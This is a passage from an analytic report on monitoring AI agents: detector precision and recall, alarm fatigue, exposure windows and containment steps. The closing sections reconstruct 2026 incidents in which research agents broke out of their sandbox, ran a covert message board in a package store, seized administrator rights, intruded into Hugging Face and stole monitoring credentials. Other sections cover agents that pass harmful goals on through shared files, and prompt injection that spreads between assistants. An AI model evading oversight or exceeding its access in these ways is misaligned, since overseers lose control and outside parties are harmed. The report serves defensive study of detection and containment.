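The precision figures of 3.4% and 33% count different things, sessions and people, so they don't show that precision rose. If an engineer's agent runs the same harmless network scan in 40 sessions, that is 40 false alarms when counted by session but one when counted by person. The detectors also had different scopes and examined different groups of employees. And the 33% is based on only three flagged people, one of them a real case, which is consistent with a long-run precision of anywhere from 1% to 91%.

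The 0.2% doesn't show an improvement either. It is a flag rate, which includes correct alarms, and Snowflake doesn't report how many of the daily flags were correct. A detector can also lower its flag rate by missing more problems. To measure an improvement, Snowflake would have to run both versions on the same sessions and check both sets of results against the same verdicts.

### What role and scope add

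The testers' results show why context matters. A tester's agent that probes the payroll server may be doing its job, while an accountant's agent that takes the same steps probably isn't. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which studies unapproved agents on company computers, argues that authorisation depends on identity and policy, not on behaviour. It describes a test in which an agent and a harmless program ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. They differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector that ignored the service had to flag both or neither.

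Older systems for monitoring employees used context in a similar way. The detector in *elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) had data on each employee's job description, department, projects and floor. It could check whether someone's searches suited her job, or whether she had sent a document to a printer far from her office.

Out-of-date context can also hide a real problem. Suppose the tester's permission to probe the payroll server ended in June but is still on the list in October. The detector would clear her agent's activity, and no alert would prompt anyone to correct the list. Missing context is easier to notice because it causes false alarms. A security analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described a sudden flood of unusual network traffic. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told his team about, and even the networking team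 at the next desks could not explain it.

False context is even more dangerous, because a dishonest employee who can edit their own authorisation records can make a theft look approved. The company should therefore take roles and permissions from a system that neither the agent nor its user can change, and give each permission an expiry date.

The tester trial can't show how often context leads the detector to miss real problems. Snowflake doesn't report planting any unauthorised activity among the 6,000 sessions, and a detector that ignored all testers would also have issued no alerts.

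### Why recall is rarely known

A company can measure precision by investigating its alarms. To measure recall, it must also find the problems the detector missed, which are among the sessions nobody opened. Snowflake's 610 sessions can't be used to measure recall because the detector had flagged all of them.

Sometimes a company learns of problems from another source. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared a US supercomputing centre's network alerts with the centre's own investigations of successful attacks. Eleven attacks happened in the period the alerts covered, and the alerts could not have revealed four of them. Recall was therefore at most 64%, although with only 11 attacks this figure is very uncertain. The centre had other detectors that might have caught the four. Recall would be lower if there were also attacks that nobody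 discovered.

### Random audits

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged trajectories, as suggested earlier for staged review, is inefficient when problems are rare. In a year, the company in the example would have about 6.5 million unflagged trajectories, 73 of which would contain a problem. If it reviewed 10,000 at random, it would probably find none. By the 3/*n* rule, a sample with no problems would mean that up to 0.03% of the unflagged trajectories, or about 1,950, could contain one. Since the detector caught 657 problems in the same year, the audit could only show that recall was probably above 25%.

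*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) addresses this difficulty with importance sampling, which reviews suspicious items more often and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the detector gives fairly high scores to 10,000 unflagged sessions and low scores to another 500,000. If the company reviews 1,000 sessions from the high-scoring group and 500 from the low-scoring group, each problem found represents 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Marchant's method also adjusts the sampling as reviewers label more sessions.

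This saves a lot of work if the missed problems have fairly high scores. If the detector scores a type of theft as completely normal, most examples will be in the low-scoring group. The audit will then probably find none and overestimate recall, or find one and add 1,000 problems to the estimate.

### Planted test cases

Because real problems are scarce, a company can test its detector by planting bad sessions. If it plants 50 and the detector flags 45, the detector's recall on such cases is 90%, with a plausible range of 78% to 97%. The analysts should not know which sessions are planted, and the company should exclude the planted sessions when it calculates precision.

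Maloof and Stephens tested a detector on a real company network. Testers used their own accounts to carry out five scenarios based on public cases, such as a system administrator collecting financial reports and a departing employee gathering confidential documents. The testers had a goal but no script, and the researchers building the detector did not know what the testers would do. The detector flagged the testers on 16 of the 19 days they were active, a recall of 84%. It flagged an average of 23 of 1,548 users a day, so even on a day when it caught a tester, more than nine out of ten flagged people were probably innocent.

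*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) used data from about 5,500 employees. An independent team added invented misconduct to real employees' records and revealed the planted cases only after the researchers had submitted their results. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. Yet only two or three of the 50 most suspicious employee-days were planted cases. That was 65 times as many as chance would predict, given a base rate of 0.08%.

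Senator and colleagues assumed that all the unplanted activity was legitimate, so if a detector had found a real thief, the detection would have counted as a false alarm. They considered this reasonable because real cases were rare.

Planted cases are better tests when they are realistic. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote theirs as episodes of a fictional crime series, then converted the characters' actions into log data and added it to real users' activity. Writing stories helps make human motives realistic, but it is less suited to an agent's mistakes, which don't follow a plot. The simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge* also showed that a reviewing model may find planted faults much more easily than natural ones. A company could therefore also replay its own past incidents with the names and details changed.

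### Several independent reviewers

If two reviewers examine the same sessions separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds 40 problems, the other finds 30, and 24 problems are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all problems, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the reviewers found 46, so they missed about four.

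This works only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose there are 100 problems, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and both reviewers find all of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Their findings overlap completely, so the calculation gives a total of 60 problems instead of 100.

Language models' mistakes overlap, sometimes heavily. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

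Snowflake used three reasoning models to review every trace in its evaluation, including those the detector had considered harmless, and sent disagreements to people. This is better than a majority vote because one dissenting model is enough to get a case reviewed, whereas a majority can overrule models that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

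However, nobody checks a session that all three models wrongly clear, and Snowflake doesn't report how often the models disagreed or what the human reviewers found. Its review therefore gives no figure for recall. If the reviewers also checked a random sample of the sessions on which the models agreed, they would have some evidence about the models' shared mistakes.

### The people who read the alarms

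If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the 180 false alarms in the example would take 30 hours a day, the work of about four full-time analysts. Snowflake's 36 flags would take at most six hours, and Salesforce's fewer than 30 alerts a day would take less than five.

Ordinary security teams receive far more alerts. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had nine security staff and between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, though software handled some of them automatically. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of the alerts, and failed attacks for at least 27%. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

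Alahmadi and colleagues found that the distinction between false positives and benign triggers explains a disagreement in earlier research. One study had reported that analysts did not see false positives as a major problem, but 14 of the 20 security practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed agreed that their tools often produced them. One analyst they interviewed put the share of false alarms at 99%. Most of these false alarms were benign triggers. For example, one customer sold drop-leaf tables, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

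Snowflake's 561 authorised sessions are similar. They take as much of an analyst's time as any other false alarm, but the solution is to give the detector more context rather than repair a faulty rule.

Too many alarms can cause people to ignore a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system raised an alarm about the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The 2000 version of Axelsson's paper cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false.

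*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects the people who review them. Its 51 volunteers, many of them students, each judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. One group received 25 false alarms and the other 43. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. Both groups typically recognised about 85% of the real alarms, but the median share of escalated alarms that were real was 80% in the group with fewer false alarms and 33% in the group with more.

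Most of that gap probably comes from the base rate, not from worse judgement. Suppose everyone escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, 80% of the escalations are correct. With 7 real and 43 false alarms, only 39% are. The two groups judged almost the same share of all alarms correctly, about three-quarters, so the extra time is clearer evidence that false alarms are a burden. The test lasted less than an hour, so it can't show the effect of months of false alarms. In an earlier experiment, people missed more of the phishing emails when only 1% of the messages were malicious, which is close to the precision in the example.

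False alarms can also affect the employees being monitored. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a warning that an employee must acknowledge interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. If the detector automatically stops an agent, each false alarm may also interrupt useful work.

Finally, reviewers' mistakes can distort measured precision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct reason. Suppose reviewers with that error rate examine 100 alarms, of which three are real. They would confirm two or three of the real ones and about 16 of the false ones, so the detector's precision would appear to be 19% instead of 3%. Snowflake requires its reviewers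 to write down a reason for every verdict, which lets a second person check the verdict.

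## How much harm does earlier detection prevent?

Even a correct alarm can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. The exposure window runs from an agent's first harmful action until something stops the agent. In that time, the log of the action has to reach the detector, the detector has to score the session, a person may have to review the alarm, and the company has to contain the problem, for example by ending the session or revoking an access token.

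### A million records at 20 a second

Suppose the retailer's agent starts copying a table of one million customer records at 20 records a second. A simple model gives the number it reads before it is stopped:

Records exposed = the smaller of (records in the table) and (reading rate × exposure window)

The table applies the model to three invented set-ups.

| Stage | Nightly scoring | Continuous scoring | Automatic stop |
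|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 2 seconds |
| Scoring | 11 hours | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Human review | 45 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| Containment | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Exposure window | 12 hours | 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Records exposed | 864,000 | 36,000 | 200 |

The agent needs only about 14 hours to read the whole table, so it would finish within a 24-hour window. Shortening the window to 14 hours would save no records, but shortening it to 12 would save 136,000. Salesforce's pilot, with its delay of 12 to 24 hours, would therefore have saved at most 136,000 records.

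Halving the review time would reduce the number of records exposed by 27,000 (3%) in the nightly set-up and by 12,000 (a third) in the continuous set-up.

A slow detector can prevent more harm than a fast one, because it may have more information and miss fewer thefts. Suppose one detector stops the agent after 10 seconds but catches only half of all thefts, and another takes 12 hours but catches 90%. If an undetected thief eventually copies the whole table, the average theft exposes about 500,000 records with the fast detector and 878,000 with the slow one. But if the thief reads only one record a minute, the average is still about 500,000 with the fast detector and falls to about 101,000 with the slow one. The retailer could run both, since they suit different thefts.

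In the model, every record adds the same amount of harm. That is reasonable for a customer list but not for the secret merger, which an agent could infer from three sources. Once the agent has read all three, stopping it from reading a fourth prevents little further harm.

It also treats a record as exposed once the agent has read it, even if the data never leaves the company. If the agent gathers all its data first and uploads it in the thirteenth hour, a 12-hour window is short enough to prevent the leak. If it emails each page of results as it goes, some data gets out even with a 10-second window.

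### How long companies take today

Most published figures for detecting breaches are in days or months. The 2026 edition of the Ponemon Institute's yearly study, sponsored by IBM, covered 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). On average, they took 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The total, 247 days, rose after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

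The security company Mandiant reports much shorter times. Its measure, dwell time, is the period before anyone detects the intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant's measure ends at detection, while IBM's continues until containment. A few very long breaches also raise an average much more than a median.

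Insider incidents may be the closest comparison for agents, because employees also start with valid access. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) reports that companies took an average of 67 days to contain an incident, down from 81 in 2024, and contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days. The insider-threat vendor DTEX sponsored the study.

Both studies link faster containment to lower costs. In IBM's study, breaches cost an average of $4.32 million when companies contained them within 200 days and $5.65 million when they took longer. Ponemon gives average costs of $14.2 million when containment takes less than 30 days and $21.9 million when it takes more than 90. Neither comparison proves that faster containment reduced costs, because large and complicated breaches take longer to contain and would cost more anyway. IBM's sample also included only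 breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so it excludes thefts as large as a million records.

Finding a breach sooner doesn't guarantee faster containment. IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026) compares Indian organisations by their use of AI and automation in security. Those with extensive use identified breaches 61 days sooner than those with none (175 days versus 236) but took 6 days longer to contain them (81 versus 75).

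None of these figures is specific to agents. If an agent copies a table in 14 hours, cutting the total from 247 days to 200 would not protect any records in that table. But customers could cancel their cards or watch for fraud 47 days earlier, and the company might stop the agent before it copies other tables.

### When one problem becomes many

Stopping an agent doesn't end the harm if the agent has already passed data on. It may have saved customers' details in notes that other agents read, sent them in a message, or included them in a task for a helper agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives an example of a leak that involves no attacker. A research group's agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks about the group's activities, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals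 the scientist's unpublished work.

Suppose the number of affected items (notes, messages and tasks) doubles every 10 minutes:

Affected items = 2^(minutes / 10)

One item becomes 8 after 30 minutes and 4,096 after two hours. Stopping the spread after 30 minutes instead of two hours would avoid 99.8% of the clean-up. If the agent only reads data at a steady rate, stopping it that much earlier would avoid 75% of the exposure.

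Doubling describes only the early part of an outbreak, when most agents are unaffected and each affected agent passes the problem on faster than anyone corrects it. If the affected items were agents, a company with 50 agents would have no unaffected ones left within an hour. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, gives a rule of thumb that an idea tends to spread exponentially when agents interact with more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that each contact passes the idea on. If *p* is 20%, that means more than five others.

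Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, developed a more detailed model for teams of agents that work in rounds and read each other's messages. While few agents are affected, the number changes in each round by a factor of about:

Growth per round = 1 − δ + β × ρ

Here β is the probability that an affected agent's message causes a reader to adopt the error, and δ is the rate at which affected agents drop it. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how connected the network is. If every agent reads messages from exactly three others, ρ is 3. For a network where agents message each other freely, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With these values and ρ = 3, the growth factor is 2.09, so the number of affected agents would roughly double each round. If a round took 10 minutes, this would match the example above. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a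 heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

The growth also depends on how a company connects its agents. Xie and colleagues tested six common frameworks for building teams of agents by planting an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions. In five of the six, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer. When agents worked in a chain, the error spread one agent at a time, so a doubling model would not fit. When a central agent directed the others, the error reached all of them almost immediately after the central agent accepted it.

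In two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted in that agent spread to the whole team, while the same error planted in a worker spread to only 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other. A company that can't monitor every agent closely should therefore start by monitoring those that coordinate others or summarise their work.

Correcting the error later also left more work to clean up. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of work that relied on the error. The average rose to 2.9 by step 4 and 3.9 by step 6. This growth is steady, but each of these rounds can contain assumptions that later work depends on.

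Hostile instructions can spread even between agents that can't message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who each had a private assistant and exchanged documents. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, instructions planted in one document reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight steps. The researchers tuned the attack to each model beforehand, so these figures don't show how often such outbreaks would happen. The main version of the attack also needed the assistants to contact an outside server, which strict limits on outgoing connections would block.

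Agents may be much more likely to continue harmful work than to start it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in 20 scenarios with four model set-ups. The agents carried out harmful actions in 0% to 5% of cases on normal tasks, and in 40% to 95% of cases when they took over from another agent that had already begun something unsafe. The rate after a takeover was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the agents received the same harmful goal as a direct request.

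Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe trajectories and inserted them directly, so they did not observe an outbreak spreading on its own. Still, the results suggest that an agent's good record on ordinary tasks does little to predict what it will do after reading another agent's bad plan.

### Checking before the action or afterwards

A check that runs before an action can prevent harm completely, while a review afterwards can only limit it. The difference matters most for actions the company can't undo. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, the company can restore it the next day, but if an agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the company can only ask the stranger to delete it.

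Survey results suggest that companies often fail to stop data loss before it happens. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) reports a survey of 433 IT and security professionals about data loss prevention (DLP) software. Among those who had experienced data loss, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* adds that just over a third of incidents were caught after the data had left. It describes the 16% as a share of all reported detections, which is broader than the alliance's wording.

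The survey covers all data loss, not just loss caused by agents. Its sponsor, Jazz, sells a rival to conventional DLP software and benefits from results that make conventional software look weak. The survey also asked about each company's most significant incident, which is unlikely to be a leak that the software blocked, so DLP could block much more than 16% of all attempted leaks. The alliance says that false alarms and pressure from the business limit how strictly companies enforce their rules.

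Checking actions before they run delays work. A policy engine usually adds milliseconds, but a reviewing model may take seconds. If it took five seconds to approve each of 80 database searches, the task would take almost seven minutes longer. Wrong refusals also interrupt work. Anthropic's two-step reviewer wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, about 6% of harmless sessions with 15 actions each would have at least one wrong refusal.

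Xie and colleagues measured these drawbacks for several checks on messages between agents. Their own method splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradictory claims to the sender for correction. The fast mode passes on uncertain claims with a warning, the balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies every uncertain claim.

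The table compares these modes with self-review by the agents, a guardrail that evaluates whole messages, and a guard that controls which agent may act next. The time and token figures cover only runs that produced a usable result without the planted error.

| Check | Final result free of the error | Usable result free of the error | Seconds per usable result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
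| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 92 | 12,749 |
| Guardrail on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 99 | 19,902 |
| Guard on the order of agents | 76% | 16% | 65 | 13,323 |
| Claim check, fast | 89% | 88% | 150 | 21,227 |
| Claim check, balanced | 93% | 91% | 180 | 30,844 |
| Claim check, strict | 94% | 93% | 218 | 57,610 |

The guardrail kept the error out of 79% of the final results, but mostly by preventing the team from finishing its work. A company that looked only at the first column would greatly overestimate the guardrail's usefulness. The strict mode used almost twice as many tokens as the balanced mode for a gain of one or two percentage points, which might be worthwhile for a payment but probably not for a meeting summary.

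The retailer could combine the two kinds of check by letting its agents read individual records freely and reviewing the sessions later, but checking emails to outsiders, large refunds and permanent deletions before they happen. It should also check changes to shared memory before they are made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that corrupt data in shared memory can spread faster than checks on each agent can contain it, because every agent relies on that memory.

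### Stopping the agent and finding the copies

Detection achieves little if nothing acts on it. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that blocks or returns bad claims, their system still examined every message but kept the error out of only 3.1% of final results, compared with 2.2% when there was no defence. The system without blocking also used almost five times as many tokens as having no defence.

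A company can contain an agent in several ways, each of which leaves something for another measure to deal with.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows bulk copying, even before an alarm | Slow copying |
| Pausing the session | Stops new steps and keeps the work so far | Stolen tokens and programs running elsewhere |
| Ending the session | Stops the agent's current run | The same, and the agent may start again |
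| Revoking the token | Stops anyone from using that credential | Other credentials and data already taken |
| Tracing and removing copies | Stops other agents from reusing the data | Copies outside the company |

A rate limit is unusual because it reduces harm even if detection is no faster. If the retailer limited the agent to one record a second, a 12-hour window would expose 43,200 records instead of 864,000, and copying the whole table would take more than 11 days. But the kettle recall, which involves 40,000 records, would then take 11 hours, so a manager would need a way to raise the limit for an approved task.

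In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, the cloud provider AWS recommends a fixed order for the remaining steps. The company first saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then blocks the agent's credentials and tells other systems that the agent is in quarantine. AWS warns against stopping only the agent's process, because someone could restart it with the same identity and permissions.

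Taking the snapshot first preserves evidence, but the agent may still be working. An agent that reads 20 records a second can read another 1,200 during a one-minute snapshot. Pausing the agent before saving its state would avoid this, where the platform allows it.

Revoking a token may also take effect late, because some services check only its signature and expiry date and accept it until it expires. If the token has an hour left, a thief could read another 72,000 records. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk. With delegated access, blocking an employee's login to stop her agent also stops her own work. Giving the agent a separate credential avoids this.

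To find the copies, an investigator has to trace everything the session wrote, including files, messages, notes and tasks for other agents. Shared task numbers in the logs make this much easier. Xie and colleagues' system keeps a graph of where each claim came from and which later claims relied on it, and can also build this graph from old logs. Clearing only the agent's memory may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents saved their harmful goals for later agents. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

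Isolation can also be weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues found that two test environments could exchange data over a default network even though they ran in separate containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. Turning off the receiving container's network blocked the exchange. If data reaches another company's agent, the first company may not be able to follow it at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a company may be unable to see or control how a problem spreads between organisations.

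The investigation also needs logs from before the harm began. Kutscher reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware remained in some systems for nearly 400 days, so the usual 90 days of logs could not show how they had entered. If an agent had been copying a few records a day for a year, 90 days of logs would not show how the copying began either.

### Stopping without asking a person

The main argument for stopping agents automatically is speed. AWS warns that an agent may keep running for hours if someone has to quarantine it manually. Even during a 30-minute human review, OpenAI's target for its own agents, the agent in the example would collect 36,000 records. Attackers are also leaving less time between a minor warning and serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between criminals breaking into a network and handing their access to a second group, which might then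 deploy ransomware, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The argument against them is that most alarms may be false. The earlier detector with a precision of 1% would stop about 180 harmless sessions a day. Automatic stops are still worthwhile if:

Precision × harm prevented by a correct stop > (1 − precision) × cost of a wrong stop

At a precision of 1%, a correct stop has to prevent at least 99 times as much harm as a wrong stop causes. If pausing a harmless session costs $20 in delayed work, a correct pause must prevent more than $1,980 of harm on average. A pause that saves most of a customer table probably prevents that much, but one that prevents a badly worded email doesn't. At a precision of 50%, the harm prevented would only have to exceed $20. The comparison should count only harm that a person would have been too late to prevent.

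A wrong stop can also do far more than $20 of harm. If a detector flagged the kettle recall as theft, customers would keep using a dangerous product while the agent was stopped. An agent stopped halfway through a return might have refunded the money without cancelling the replacement. An attacker who learns what triggers the detector could set it off deliberately to shut down the support desk.

AWS suggests circuit breakers, which send work to a safe alternative when an agent becomes unavailable. For example, the support desk could pass customers to human staff. AWS also recommends testing the containment procedure every quarter and letting people quarantine or restore an agent by hand. Many companies may lack even a basic way to stop their AI systems. *Data Security & Compliance Risk* (2026), a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, found that 64% of organisations used AI in production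 but only 30% had formally deployed a kill switch.

AWS advises that more than one person approve an agent's restart, so that it doesn't happen too early. That makes sense after a suspected theft, but it would be unworkable for 180 false alarms a day. The retailer could instead match the response to the evidence. A moderately unusual session might keep reading but lose the ability to send data outside the company. A session that reads hundreds of unrelated records could pause until one analyst approves it. The retailer would revoke a token and require a second approval only if it had strong evidence that the token was stolen.

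## How were real incidents noticed?

Two intrusions in 2026 left enough dated evidence to show how people noticed them. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. These agents ran inside OpenAI without the safeguards of its public products, so a retailer's customer support agent would probably behave better. The delays in noticing the intrusions are still relevant to other companies because their causes could arise at any company, such as logs nobody was reading and an inbox that staff checked once a day.

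### Notes left in a package store

OpenAI tried to keep many of its research agents off the internet. To let them install software, it ran an internal store of software packages using a product called Artifactory. Agents first wrote a file to the store on 20 April, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein data file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. They could do this because OpenAI had given them all the same login, which let them write to the store as well as download from it.

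By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest human observation in OpenAI's account, about 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or what anyone did about it, but concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

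The model that later drove the intrusion was trained while the message board existed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of training for a "highly persistent" model, apparently this one, to 11 June, more than two weeks after the team's observation. During training, agents were sometimes rewarded for completing tasks by probing systems they should have left alone, which can make a model more likely to probe such systems again. OpenAI found that this probing increased over the part of a training run it examined. If OpenAI had closed the message board in May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn from it.

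### An alert and an outage

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, the systematic probing of a network for services that respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. They found that agents in the test were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. Although the alert was correct and responders had found the right source, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

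OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Perhaps a port sweep seemed normal for agents whose task was to attack something, as probing is for the testers at Snowflake. But the task in ExploitGym is to attack a particular program inside the test, not the package store.

The agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before the alert. They kept using it so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and responders restoring the store found an unauthorised account and added software that let agents run commands there. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents that put less load on the store might have kept their access longer, because the outage made people look closely.

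The repair closed the flaws OpenAI knew about but didn't change the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the message board and its importance, even though responders had found it eight days earlier. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a new route, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

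At 12:56 on 6 July, the rebuilt store's log recorded three failed attempts to reach outside addresses, 35 hours before one succeeded. These suggested that agents were still trying to get out, although failed requests are easy to ignore because they do no harm. An alert on these attempts would have reached staff before the tests resumed.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold solutions to their test tasks. The first confirmed disclosure came on Saturday 11 July at 04:38 UTC, when a Hugging Face server returned confidential settings. By Monday, agents had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

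Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes monitoring software in which a language model separates real security signals from daily noise. No single signal revealed the intrusion, and the company credits the detection to the correlation between several. This resembles staged review, except that the model was reading signals from Hugging Face's own systems instead of an agent's trajectory.

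Hugging Face says only that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July or later. If so, the agents had been inside for at least nearly two days before anyone noticed. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some signals appeared over the weekend and no one looked at them until later, although the company doesn't say so.

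Hugging Face's later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In the first two days, before the intrusion itself, agents were preparing on other companies' services. The average is fewer than three actions a minute, which might not stand out in the traffic of a large website. There were probably much faster bursts, but the average helps explain why a combination of signals worked where counting actions alone might have failed.

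The time of the last recovered action is the best available estimate of when the incident was contained. By that estimate, the exposure window at Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours from the first confirmed disclosure.

Hugging Face used language models to read the log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A company that relies on a reviewing model should check beforehand that the model will process the log of an attack.

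On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know who was running the agent or which model it used.

### How OpenAI discovered its own part

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison gives the date as 16 July.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts connected to the package store. The agents involved were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says these attacks did not contribute to the intrusion, which it therefore found while investigating something else. Without the later attacks, OpenAI might have depended on Hugging Face to trace the agents back to OpenAI.

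Responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. At 14:43, an agent had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI's new target is to disprove an alarm or pause the work within an hour. If responders had met that target, they would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agent read the secrets.

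Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

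The companies made the link by comparing a few names and keys. If Hugging Face had already found the network name by 17 July, a comparison that day could have revealed it three days earlier. A company that runs agents could routinely ask the victim of a nearby incident for the addresses and accounts involved, then search its own logs for them.

Containment took longer than discovery. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the store the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the model family had stopped, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use and shut it down. A complete inventory of running models would have avoided that gap.

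### Reuters' account and OpenAI's objection

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters on 24 July that, according to their sources, OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when the reporters asked what they were. Their account can be compared with OpenAI's own report, published a month later.

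| Question | Satter and colleagues, 24 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| When did agents first try to get out? | Around 9 July | First failed attempt on 8 May, success by 26 May, and success again on 8 July |
| When did OpenAI realise its agents were responsible? | After 16 July | 20 July |
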